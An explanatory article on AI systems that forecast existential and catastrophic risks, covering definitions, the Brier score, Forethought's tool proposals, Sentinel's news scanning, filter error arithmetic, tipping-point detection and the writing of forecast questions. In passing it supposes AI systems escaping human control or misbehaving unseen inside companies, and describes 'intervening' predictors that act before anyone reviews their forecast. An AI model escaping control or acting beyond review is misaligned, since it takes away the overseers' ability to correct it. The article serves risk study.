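# Using AI to forecast and pre-empt existential risks, and the dangers of such predictors

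## What the proposal is and what it has to achieve

An AI predictor of existential risk is an AI system built to forecast threats to humanity as a whole, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, or an AI system that escapes human control. It is meant to give people enough warning to pre-empt a threat, which means acting against it before it materialises. Governments and scientists have long tried to foresee disasters, mostly by hand and one hazard at a time. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from large bodies of text, have made a broader attempt practical because they can read the news, look up comparable past cases and estimate the probability of an event at very low cost.

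### Existential risk and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An outcome can therefore count even if humanity survives it. Such outcomes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a stable world regime that permanently blocks further progress. A disaster that humanity can recover from does not count, however terrible, and Bostrom puts a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan in this category.

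A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, but thresholds vary widely. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts, superforecasters (people with top-ranked records in forecasting tournaments) and the public, sets the threshold at the death of more than a tenth of the world's population, roughly 800 million people, within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), two groups at MIT set a far lower threshold for their panel of 272 experts: more than one million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

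The MIT panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. (These are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event assuming that something else happens.) The panels had different members, but most of the gap is probably because the survey's threshold for a catastrophe is 800 times higher.

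The U.S. Code uses yet another set of definitions, in which existential risk covers only human extinction and global catastrophic risk covers events that significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide, with no numerical threshold. The Secretary of Homeland Security must report to Congress on both every ten years and include expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years. Congress has therefore already asked for such probabilities, but a ten-year cycle is much too slow for a threat that grows in months.

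### Why trial and error fails

People learned to manage fires, epidemics and reactor accidents by suffering them and then changing their habits. Bostrom points out that this cannot work for existential risks, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. A global catastrophe would leave survivors who could learn from it, but only after hundreds of millions of deaths, and modern history has no event of that size to study in advance. Bostrom notes that the Spanish flu and both world wars scarcely register on a graph of world population over the last century.

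Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened. Human extinction has never happened, so its base rate is zero. This suggests that the risk from natural hazards is low, because if nature had carried even a 1% chance of extinction per century, the odds of humanity lasting 200,000 years would have been about two in a billion. But our survival so far is almost no evidence about engineered viruses or advanced AI, which Bostrom describes as threats "we have no track record of surviving". Milder versions of a disaster sometimes help, as small meteor impacts help astronomers estimate large ones, but most of the serious man-made risks have no such precedent.

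A calculation that shows a disaster to be very unlikely may also contain a mistake. Let $A$ stand for "the analysis is sound" and $X$ for the disaster. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

Suppose a sound analysis would put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand has a fatal flaw, and in those cases the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of about one in a million, a thousand times larger than the original estimate. These figures are only an illustration, but they show why Bostrom thinks most of the risk often lies in the chance that the assessment is wrong. When a predictor gives a risk of one in a billion, the main concern is therefore its own error rate.

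One way around the missing data is to forecast the steps that could lead to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends estimating the probability that society preserves itself, or recovers, after a specified disruption involving AI, instead of the probability that AI causes extinction. Researchers can study that question if they specify the tasks, how people deploy the system, how long they observe it and what counts as success. Precursors, which are observable events that tend to come before a catastrophe, are valuable for the same reason. Forecasting the final step to extinction still requires assumptions about transitions that nobody has seen.

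### Probabilities and the Brier score

A probability forecast states how likely an event is by a certain date, such as a 20% chance that health authorities confirm a new virus spreading between people before the end of June. Whether or not they confirm one, the outcome alone does not show whether the forecaster was right. Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic test, before which there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but given what was known at the time, it was a real risk. A warning can be reasonable and still turn out to be a false alarm, meaning that the threat was not real or would not have materialised.

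Judging a forecaster therefore takes many questions. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in five of the events given a 20% chance should occur. Calibration alone is a modest achievement, because someone who gives the correct base rate every year is calibrated without ever distinguishing a dangerous year from a quiet one.

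The Brier score takes account of both qualities. For $N$ questions, with forecast $p_i$ and outcome $o_i$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), it is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. A 20% forecast of an event that does not happen scores $(0.2-0)^2 = 0.04$. Had the event happened, the same forecast would have scored $(0.2-1)^2 = 0.64$. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

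The score rewards honesty. If the true probability is $q$, a forecast of $p$ earns on average

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$, so nobody gains by exaggerating. The same formula exposes a weakness that matters a lot for catastrophes. Take events with a true probability of 1%. A forecaster who always says 0% does worse than a perfect one by only $(0.01)^2 = 0.0001$ per question, and misses every disaster. Average scores alone will hardly separate the two until a disaster occurs, and often not even then.

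### The case for building predictors early

In March 2025, the research organisation Forethought published *AI Tools for Existential Security*, in which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today and propose using that progress to reduce the risk. They favour three clusters of applications. Epistemic tools help people see what is coming and know what is reliable. These include AI forecasting, especially of new technologies and their strategic effects. Coordination tools help rivals make and keep agreements, for example by verifying treaties. Risk-targeted tools each address a particular danger, for example by automating AI safety research or monitoring for pandemic viruses. Forecasts could also help with coordination, since two governments that trust the same system's track record have one less source of disagreement.

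Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect markets to supply most valuable tools soon after they become feasible, and they find it hard to imagine bringing one forward by decades. They think some tools could arrive a few weeks or months earlier, and neglected ones perhaps years earlier. They argue that a few months can matter when AI is improving quickly, because the order in which capabilities arrive may change. Suppose AI systems can help an amateur to design a pandemic virus from March onwards, and a screening system that catches such designs is ready in July. The world is then exposed for four months. Bringing the screening system forward by five months would prevent that exposure, provided that laboratories also have time to install it.

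A funder can gain those months by paying for training data, benchmarks, or software that gets more out of existing models, or by pressing AI companies to give the work more computing power. Sometimes the obstacle is more mundane, such as a bad interface or an institution that does not trust the tool.

One actor can do much of this alone. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) contrasts it with attempts to slow dangerous technology, where a real delay needs wide agreement because a competitor can take up a risky project that one developer gives up. A good forecasting tool needs only one builder, and few people will object to it. This argument is convincing for building the tool but not for acting on its forecasts, because closing a border or halting a rival's research affects people who never agreed to trust the predictor.

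The head start could also achieve nothing. Forethought concedes that a charitable project may merely displace work that a company would have done anyway, or that the next generation of models may make it obsolete. It suggests working where the market pays badly and on things that last, such as good datasets. The first worry has some force for forecasting, since Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* accepts that investors probably already want to fund forecasting tools. But a trading firm that pays for forecasts of the oil price has little reason to pay for forecasts of human extinction. Reducing existential risk is a global public good, as Bostrom observed, and markets tend to undersupply such goods. The case for deliberate effort is therefore much stronger for catastrophe questions, tests and monitoring than for forecasting software in general.

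Some critics fear that any work on AI applications speeds up AI as a whole and brings the danger closer. Forethought thinks the effect is very small for tools peripheral to AI research, where extra hype speeds up progress and the diversion of talented people slows it. Where a tool would noticeably speed up AI research, Forethought counts that as a harm to weigh against the benefit. People who think each lost month matters a great deal will weigh the two differently. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt still suggest that around 30% of people in the existential risk field should make such applications their focus now.

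### Forethought's design sketches and the reckless user

Forethought's *Design sketches* (February 2026) describes what some of these tools might look like. The first is "ambient superforecasting", which would be as easy to use as a search engine. A user would type a loose question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system would turn it into several precise questions, find sets of comparable past cases, search for current evidence and return probabilities, with a note on where the precise questions differ from what the user meant.

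"Scenario planning on tap" would explore what might follow from a decision. AI models would play the main actors, and another model, the game master, would decide the results of their moves. The system would repeat the simulation hundreds of times and report the turning points. The remaining sketch, automated OSINT (open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information), deals with the present. For any news story, it would list the likely motives of the people involved and what the story implies about facts they have not disclosed.

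Forecasting is the most advanced of the three. Forethought rated current systems as comparable to strong human performers, and developers get clear feedback because questions resolve and the scores can guide further training. But base rates are least useful for some of the most important questions, and language models often fail to identify questions outside their training experience. Forethought adds that very long-run forecasts are hard to check. Forecasts of existential catastrophe tend to have all of these problems, so a good record on elections and wars is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe than it seems.

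Scenario planning has even slower feedback, because nobody can check a story about 2030 until 2030, and a bias in the game master would distort everything that follows. A foresight practitioner who commented on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* said that, in their experience, the main value of such exercises comes from putting decision-makers in a room and making them think about the future. They objected that a machine that hands decision-makers four finished options removes that value.

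Other designs are more ambitious. *Save 2050* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a planetary system that pools the judgments of people and AI models and uses large simulations to merge them into "predicted worlds" that people can inspect. The technologies Zhang says it needs include an automatic way to settle long-range questions and a way to govern forecasts that change the future they describe.

Forethought calls its tools for better foresight "double-edged swords". It warns that they could help someone plan a scheme at the world's expense, and that if more computing power keeps improving forecasts, the richest actors could outmanoeuvre everybody else. It thinks the tools will probably do more good than harm, especially if many people have them, but says this judgement is worth revisiting.

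Lukas Finnveden gave a better argument in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Finnveden argues that almost no powerful person wants humanity to die out, so most extinction risk comes from "unforced errors", which accurate beliefs would prevent. Finnveden would also give companies, governments and opposition parties strong AI tools at about the same time, so that each can check the others. These tools would help less with a leader who understands the risk of disaster and accepts it to win, and an accurate forecast that a rival is about to pull ahead could make such a leader more reckless.

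### From a first sign to an action

A forecast protects nobody until someone has done the work on either side of it. Consider a cluster of severe pneumonia cases in a port city:

1. Scan: a system that searches hospital reports and news for early signs of unlisted threats (horizon scanning) picks out the cluster.
2. Ask: an analyst turns the vague worry into a question with a date and a test, such as whether the virus will reach five countries within 60 days.
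3. Forecast: people, AI models or both give a probability.
4. Test: evaluators compare the forecaster's earlier probabilities with what happened, to see how much weight this one deserves.
5. Decide: officials compare the probability with a trigger, a threshold fixed in advance whose crossing sets off an agreed action.
6. Act: a health agency restricts travel, or starts to make a vaccine.

The early steps limit the later ones, because more accurate forecasting doesn't help with a threat that nobody has asked forecasters about. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the central weakness of current risk analysis for advanced AI is that analysts cannot list the disasters whose probabilities they should estimate. They propose that one group invents and refines detailed scenarios while another, working independently like insurance underwriters, estimates how likely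 each one is and how much damage it would do.

Predictors also differ in how much of the process from forecasting to action they take over. An advisory predictor, such as ambient superforecasting, gives forecasts on request, and people can ignore them. An alarm-raising predictor monitors continuously and issues warnings without being asked. Sentinel's *EU may shoot down Russian jets next*, a brief that sets forecasters' probabilities beside news of possible threats, comes close to this with people in the loop, and the Soviet VRYAN program of the 1980s was meant to warn of an American nuclear attack. An intervening predictor acts on its own forecast, for example by refusing an order for dangerous DNA. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that sufficiently robust AI systems could even enforce parts of a treaty.

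The same mistaken 90% forecast has different consequences in each case. An adviser's user can ask for the evidence and take time to decide, whereas an alarm may leave officials only an hour, and a system that intervenes will have acted before anyone reviews the forecast. Any step can fail, from noticing a sign of danger to acting on a sound warning. The predictor can also create risks by provoking an attack, changing the outcome it forecasts, spreading dangerous knowledge, producing false forecasts from planted evidence or giving too much power to whoever runs it.

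## Scanning for early signs of a new threat

Most horizon scanners still look for new threats by asking experts what worries them, which takes months and produces a list of topics. Language models now allow software to search millions of news items a week for events that might be the start of a disaster. Epidemiologists and climate scientists also monitor data such as case counts and ocean measurements for patterns that tend to come before a sudden change.

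### How a panel of experts scans the horizon

Expert scans usually follow some version of the Delphi method. Participants give their judgments anonymously, learn what the others thought and why, then judge again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and judging again lets people change their minds without losing face.

Kemp, Adam and colleagues, in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, describe one such exercise in detail. Their 38 participants, from six continents, looked for developments in bioengineering that society should prepare for:

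1. Submit: each participant proposed two to five issues that were "novel, plausible and high-impact". The organisers wanted narrow issues, such as a coming change in the rules for modified crops, and merged the duplicates into a list of 83.
2. Score: participants privately gave every issue a different score from 0 to 1,000 and noted whether they had heard of it before. The 41 issues with the highest average went forward.
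3. Investigate: at least two "cynics" researched each remaining issue in more depth.
4. Discuss: 25 of the participants met in Cambridge in October 2019 and spent about ten minutes on each issue. Whoever had proposed it kept quiet until three others had spoken.
5. Score again: participants voted anonymously after each discussion, and the top 20 issues became the published list.

People use a scale of 0 to 1,000 very differently, so the organisers converted each score $s$ into a z-score,

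$$z = \frac{s - \bar{s}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is that participant's average score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their scores. Someone who gives everything between 800 and 900 then has as much influence as someone who uses the whole scale.

Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first vote. This suggests that a survey of experts without research or discussion would have produced a rather different list, although some of the change may have come from the absence of 13 voters. It doesn't prove that the second list was better.

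Kemp and colleagues also tried to make the list less cautious by secretly asking two participants to act as devil's advocates and propose more speculative issues. Six of the pair's nine proposals reached the shortlist and four reached the final 20, a much better rate than for proposals in general. But their proposals were only slightly more novel. On average, 68% of participants had already heard of them, compared with 70% for all issues. A panel mostly collects what its members already know, so it is useful to a less informed government but less likely to find a threat that would surprise the experts too.

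The evidence that these scans work is encouraging but thin. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of a long-running Delphi exercise on health care, which got 14 of 18 issues right, and conservation scans that identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before the public noticed them. But people who run scans have good reason to remember the hits, and a list of 20 topics could easily include a hit by chance. The timing can also be badly off. The 2017 bioengineering scan listed "platform technologies" for fighting new pandemics as more than ten years away, but by 2020 many of the COVID-19 vaccine candidates in testing came from such platforms.

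A larger problem in forecasting catastrophes is that these scans are infrequent. Kemp and colleagues planned to repeat theirs every three years. They held their workshop on 9 October 2019, less than three months before the first public reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. A natural virus was outside the subject of their bioengineering scan, but even a scan of infectious diseases on that schedule would have come out after the virus had spread around the world.

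### The 272-expert study of AI risks

Researchers also use the Delphi method to compare familiar threats. The largest recent example for AI is the MIT-linked panel of 272 experts, mentioned earlier for its low threshold for a catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted the panel in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They judged only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 judges. In the later rounds, they saw the others' answers and anonymous reasons and could revise their own figures. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

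The panel's main result was that, if governments and companies add no new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks are each at least 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer from these numbers that it is high. The risks overlap heavily; an AI-designed virus, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, because $1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$, but if a single event accounted for all 18 risks, the chance would be 10%.

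The threshold of $100 billion in losses also includes events far too small to threaten humanity. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the 24 risks already cause more damage than that each year. They add that their panellists are specialists in AI risk with no proven forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Although the study is a good guide to what worries these specialists, its percentages are weak evidence of how often the catastrophes will happen.

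The study has a more basic limit as a tool for finding new threats. Its 24 risks came from a taxonomy of 74 earlier frameworks, and experts could not add others. The severity scale covered harm to people, property, institutions and the environment, so experts struggled to apply it to one of the 24 risks, the possible suffering of AI systems. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their charts and asked readers not to take the low scores as a sign that the issue is unimportant. Discovering threats requires an open call for issues, as in the bioengineering scan, and a fixed list is better kept for ranking them.

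### Sentinel

The non-profit Sentinel tries to spot dangerous events within days. The fullest account of its methods is *Sentinel* (rai and NunoSempere, 2025), a funding appeal that the non-profit's leaders, Rai Sur and Nuño Sempere, posted under their forum names in November 2025. They argue that long-range scenarios that depend on many successive steps have a poor record. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened, has only an 11% chance of coming true in full. Sentinel therefore starts from events as they occur and asks which could escalate.

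However, watching events can only reveal threats that leave public traces. A secret weapons programme, or an AI system misbehaving inside a company, may leave none until it is too late. Scenarios also help people scanning for threats know what to look for, since a report of someone ordering unusual laboratory equipment means little to a reader who has never imagined what the equipment could make. Sentinel's criticism is a good reason to distrust detailed timelines, but scanners still need to have a range of possible disasters in mind.

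In 2024 Sentinel's software processed about two million news items a week. Sentinel says that language models filter the items first, and its forecasters then study what remains and assign probabilities to some of it. A cheap model does the initial filtering, and a more expensive one processes only what the cheap one selects.

Sentinel needs the cheap pass to cover sources as large as Reddit. rai and NunoSempere wanted to monitor about 100,000 Reddit forums for early signs of AI incidents, new diseases and unrest. Even a shallow reading would cost roughly 50 cents per forum, or $50,000 per round, while Sentinel was spending about $500 a month on access to AI models. By November 2025 it had begun to process Reddit. If donors paid for more engineers, it hoped to add automated translation of Chinese military and state media, and a search of social media for unusual clusters of symptoms.

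Sentinel as a whole was also small, running on about $300,000 a year. It had raised some $700,000 towards a budget of $1.6 million. It paid its five part-time forecasters around $85,000 a year in total, at rates below what they could earn elsewhere. As the software improves, Sentinel expects them to spend less time reading social media and more time deciding what the software should watch.

Sentinel continued its weekly briefs in 2026. *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East* (Sentinel, 2026), published in January, included a forecast question on whether the United States would strike Iranian territory before April. *US seizes Iranian cargo ship, Iran-US peace talks uncertain, cyberattack estimates* (Sempere, 2026), published in spring, was the year's sixteenth issue. Greenland and Iran were front-page news, so finding them didn't require a search of two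 million items. For such stories, the forecasters' probabilities are the useful part. The scanner is worth running only if it also finds dangers that newspapers overlook, and we can't tell how often it does from the fact that the briefs appear regularly.

Sentinel has published one overall measure of its forecasts, a Brier score of 0.1777. This beats the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by answering 50% to everything, but rai and NunoSempere admit that they don't know what to compare it with, because they do not select questions by difficulty. If 23% of the events in a set of questions happen, someone who answers 23% to every question scores $0.23 \times 0.77 \approx 0.177$, almost exactly Sentinel's figure. If only 5% happen, someone who answers 5% every time scores about 0.048. So 0.1777 would be good on evenly balanced questions and terrible on a list of rare disasters. A fair test would give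 the same questions to other forecasters on the same day. The score also covers only the questions that Sentinel chose to ask, so a threat that its filters discarded cannot make the score worse.

In November 2025, Sentinel had almost no capacity to act on a warning. Its leaders had cut back emergency response that year for lack of money, and no donor had funded their plans to restore it. They wanted $130,000 for an alert system that would also record volunteers' skills, $150,000 a year for someone to lead the response, $100,000 in cash that they could spend within 24 hours, and $45,000 for three drills. Their model was VaccinateCA, a volunteer project that told Californians where to find spare COVID-19 vaccine doses. Sentinel's leaders believe that much of its value depends on emergency response. They estimate that a fully funded Sentinel would reduce existential risk by 0.035 percentage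 points (range 0.004 to 0.11). Nobody can check this estimate, and the leaders acknowledge that they were asking for money when they made it.

### The arithmetic of rare signals

Suppose that two of the two million items in a week really are early signs of a catastrophe. The true number is unknown and could be zero in most weeks. Now take a filter that catches 90% of the items that matter and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It finds 1.8 of the two on average, along with about 2,000 false flags. If $b$ is the share of items that matter, $s$ the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged item matters is

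$$\frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)}.$$

That share is less than 0.1% here, even though the filter correctly classifies 99.9% of the items it scans. An analyst who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 167 hours to review the week's flags.

A second filter helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it catches 90% of the items that matter and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones that reach it. That leaves about 1.6 true signs and 20 false ones, which the analyst can read in under two hours. If the second model costs 100 times as much per item as the first, running the two in sequence costs about one-ninetieth as much as running the second on everything.

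| Stage | Items that matter | Harmless items | Chance that an item matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All news | 2 | about 2,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the first filter | 1.8 | 2,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| After the second, if errors are independent | 1.6 | 20 | 1 in 13 |
| After the second, if it repeats 30% of the first's false flags | 1.6 | 600 | 1 in 370 |

The last row shows the danger for a real system. The 1% error rate holds only if the second filter handles the harmless items the first one wrongly flagged as well as it handles other harmless items. It probably doesn't, because both models will flag items such as a vivid rumour about a laboratory leak, especially if they come from the same company or were trained on similar text. If the second model repeats 30% of the first one's false flags, 600 remain, and the analyst has 50 hours of reading. Someone who plants false signals could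 exploit the same shared weakness.

When the second filter checks only what the first has passed, shared errors lose fewer of the true signs than independent errors would. If both filters have exactly the same blind spots, everything that matters and passes the first also passes the second, so 1.8 items survive instead of 1.6. Shared errors do more harm when a team runs two filters side by side and reads whatever either of them flags. Independent filters that each catch 90% of what matters would together miss only 1%, whereas filters with identical blind spots would still miss 10%. Running the filters side by side is safer, but with the error rates above it also produces about 22,000 false flags a week.

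A scanner may miss an event that several reports describe, because its filter can discard them all for the same reason. If five articles describe an outbreak and the filter has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, it will almost never miss all five. But if the filter isn't set up to flag the symptoms as dangerous, or handles the local language poorly, it may discard every article. A new kind of threat is especially likely to cause this failure, because it resembles nothing the filter was designed to detect.

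Misses are much harder to count than false flags, because analysts see the false flags but not the discarded items. With the numbers above, the first filter throws away one important item every five weeks, among ten million harmless ones, so checking a random 10,000 discards would almost certainly find nothing. A better test is to run the filter on old news, such as the reports from Wuhan in the last days of 2019, and see whether it flags them. This test can still overrate a language model that was trained on later accounts of the same events. A team can reduce the problem by changing names and details in the old reports, or by mixing invented reports of new threats into the weekly flow without telling the analysts.

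### Disease surveillance and Google Flu Trends

Outbreak scanning shows what this kind of search can achieve. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which gathers public reports of possible health threats for analysts to assess. BlueDot, a Canadian company, searches the news in a similar way and uses airline data to predict where an outbreak will spread. On 31 December 2019, both detected the cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan.

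Press accounts that later credited BlueDot with beating the WHO by more than a week were comparing the company's private alert to clients with a public statement the WHO made on 9 January, after days of seeking information from China. The software also had little lead over people. EIOS picked up a post on ProMED, a service through which health workers share news of outbreaks, on the same day that WHO staff in China noticed a statement by Wuhan's health authorities. Software that reads public text can save hours or days once somebody has published something, but it could not help earlier in December, when doctors were already treating patients and nothing about the outbreak had been made public.

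Google Flu Trends tried to detect flu sooner than official reports could by using the searches that sick people make before any doctor reports a case. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with official US figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 that matched best. When the service launched in 2008, it could estimate the level of flu about a day after people searched, while the official figures took one to two weeks.

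Within a year of its launch, Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began in spring, outside the usual flu season. Google revised the model, but Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that its estimates were then too high in 100 of the 108 weeks after August 2011, and at one point more than double the official figure. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

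Lazer and colleagues blamed part of the failure on how Google chose the search terms. With 50 million candidate terms and only 1,152 data points to match, many terms will fit by chance or because they are popular in winter, as searches about high school basketball are. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting further searches to users, which altered the behaviour that the model was measuring. A simple projection from weeks-old official figures did better than Google's model, and combining the two did better still. A team that scans for catastrophes has far fewer than 1,152 past cases to learn from, so it should be even more suspicious of a pattern that fits them well.

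### Tipping points

Some sudden changes give a statistical warning that doesn't depend on past examples of the same disaster. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system shifts abruptly, and often irreversibly, into a different state. Stable systems recover from small disturbances, but many recover more slowly as they approach such a threshold, an effect called critical slowing down.

A simple model shows what to measure. Let $x_t$ be the system's distance from its normal state at time $t$, and let

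$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $a$ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains one step later and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock with variance $\sigma^2$. The correlation between one measurement and the next, known as the lag-1 autocorrelation, is then $a$, and the variance of the measurements is

$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}.$$

When half of each disturbance remains after a step ($a = 0.5$), the variance is $1.3\sigma^2$. It rises to $5.3\sigma^2$ at $a = 0.9$ and about $50\sigma^2$ at $a = 0.99$. A scientist who sees both the variance and the autocorrelation rising therefore has some reason to think the system is losing its ability to recover.

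The same figures can arise without any loss of stability. If $a$ stays at 0.5 while the random shocks double in size, the variance also rises to $5.3\sigma^2$. Checking the autocorrelation would catch that mistake, but autocorrelation also rises if the shocks themselves become more persistent. According to *Time Irreversibility as an Indicator of Approaching Tipping Points in Earth Subsystems* (2026), such changes in the noise make methods that look for slowing down prone to false alarms. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) improves on the basic signs with a method that produced few false alarms in simulations, although its estimates of the shift's timing had limited accuracy.

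Other shifts give no such sign. A ball can leave a bowl because somebody kicks it over the rim, or because somebody pulls the bowl sideways too quickly for the ball to follow. The bowl does not become shallower beforehand in either case. Scientists call these noise-induced and rate-induced tipping, and Huang (2025) notes that the classical indicators are ineffective for both. Many existential catastrophes would probably be more like the kick or the pull. A laboratory accident that releases an engineered virus is a single large shock, and AI capabilities could grow faster than institutions can adapt to them. Normal readings before such events would not show that the risk was low.

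Huang adds that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks to find patterns in data, has done better on shifts of both kinds. Much recent work applies it to the climate. In *Early Warning of Ocean Tipping Points*, Prime and Sinha (2026) tested neural networks on several parts of the ocean and got much better results in the Labrador Sea than in the nearby Irminger Sea. They concluded that current models cannot reliably detect tipping points.

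The most ambitious method comes from a Caltech-led group, whose work the university publicised in October 2026 in *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI*. Forty years of climate records contain no tipping points to learn from, so Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues (2023), in *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces*, trained a neural network only on a system's behaviour before the shift. The network predicted further and further ahead, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. The researchers then checked whether the predictions still obeyed a known physical law, such as the conservation of mass. Because the network is trained only on the old state, its predictions tend to violate the law once they go past the shift. The researchers take the moment when the violation crosses a set threshold as the forecast date of the tipping point.

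In a simplified simulation of low clouds, which can vanish abruptly as carbon dioxide rises, the method forecast the shift 2.45 years ahead and was wrong by about ten days. It needed only one equation, for the conservation of mass. It also forecast when an aircraft wing would lose lift in simulated air flows, including flows more turbulent than any in its training data. Traditional warning signs were unreliable in the systems the group studied. These results are impressive, but they come from simulations, where researchers have clean data and know exactly when the shift occurs.

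The method also limits false alarms. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues measure how badly the network violates the law on $n$ examples from before a shift, and set the threshold high enough that ordinary errors rarely cross it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the false alarm rate they measure differs from the true one by no more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ requires enough examples to make $\varepsilon$ no larger than $\alpha$. At 95% confidence, a limit of 7%, as in the cloud test, takes about 380 examples, and a limit of 0.1%, as in the news filter above, takes more than 1.8 million. A simulator can produce that many, but the historical record is too small. The guarantee doesn't cover missed shifts, and it holds only if future conditions before a shift resemble the examples.

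Above all, the method needs a law that the system must obey, such as the physical laws that govern clouds and the airflow over wings. Nobody has an equivalent law for a crisis between nuclear powers or a race between AI companies, so scanners for those threats still depend mainly on what people write.

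## Turning a vague threat into questions that can be forecast

Nobody can score an answer to "will a new technology destroy us?" because the question doesn't name the technology, set a date or define destruction. Someone who answers 30% can claim to have been right whatever happens.

A scorable question needs an event that outsiders could recognise, a deadline, and a resolution rule that fixes in advance who will decide the outcome and on what evidence. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used such a question about AI: will the world's population fall below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause? This is precise but nearly useless for judging forecasters, because it can't resolve "no" until 2100, and fewer than 5,000 people would be alive to score a "yes". Forecasters therefore also need questions that resolve within a few years, about precursors that would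 change their estimate of the final event.

### One threat as three questions

Take the worry that AI will help somebody start a pandemic. A question writer could replace it with these three questions:

1. **A precursor.** By 31 December 2027, will researchers publish a randomised trial in which novices with an AI model complete a fixed set of virus-making tasks at least five times as often as novices with only the internet? The trial must have at least 100 participants and a statistically significant result. If nobody publishes such a trial, the question is void.
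2. **A safeguard.** By the same date, will the United States, the European Union and China all have laws in force that make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders? Voluntary codes do not count.
3. **The outcome.** Will an epidemic that starts in 2028 through human action, accidental or deliberate, kill more than 100,000 people by the end of 2029? Five epidemiologists, named in advance, decide by majority vote in 2031 whether human action was the more likely cause.

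Most of the work in writing these questions is setting the rules for resolving them. Without the void clause in the first question, a shortage of money for trials would look like good news. The third question needs a panel because scientists can dispute the origin of an epidemic for years, as they have with COVID-19.

McCaslin and colleagues had their question writers draft several versions of each question and check each for ways it could resolve wrongly. For example, a question about AI accidents that kill 100 people would resolve "yes" too easily if it counted deaths that investigators blame entirely on human error or malice, so the writers excluded those. They also changed thresholds that made an answer almost certain, and tried to keep questions short enough for forecasters to hold in mind.

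### Maps of early signs

Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a way to choose precursors for major advances in AI. They call these early signs canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask experts what currently stands in the way of the feared event, and turn each obstacle into a milestone.
2. Have the experts draw a causal map, with an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first allows progress on the second.
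3. Pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that blocks the way to an important later milestone.

Their first example is the use of AI to manipulate elections. Researchers would interview people who run online influence campaigns, because they know best what limits them. They might say that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Specialists in language and machine learning would then map the steps towards more convincing bots. If many later steps depend on software that can detect emotion in text, regulators should watch that software closely.

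Experts are most useful when the questions match what they know. Cremer and Whittlestone would ask machine learning researchers where the methods they use every day fall short, rather than ask them to list the milestones on the way to human-level AI. They would ask psychologists which human abilities machines still lack.

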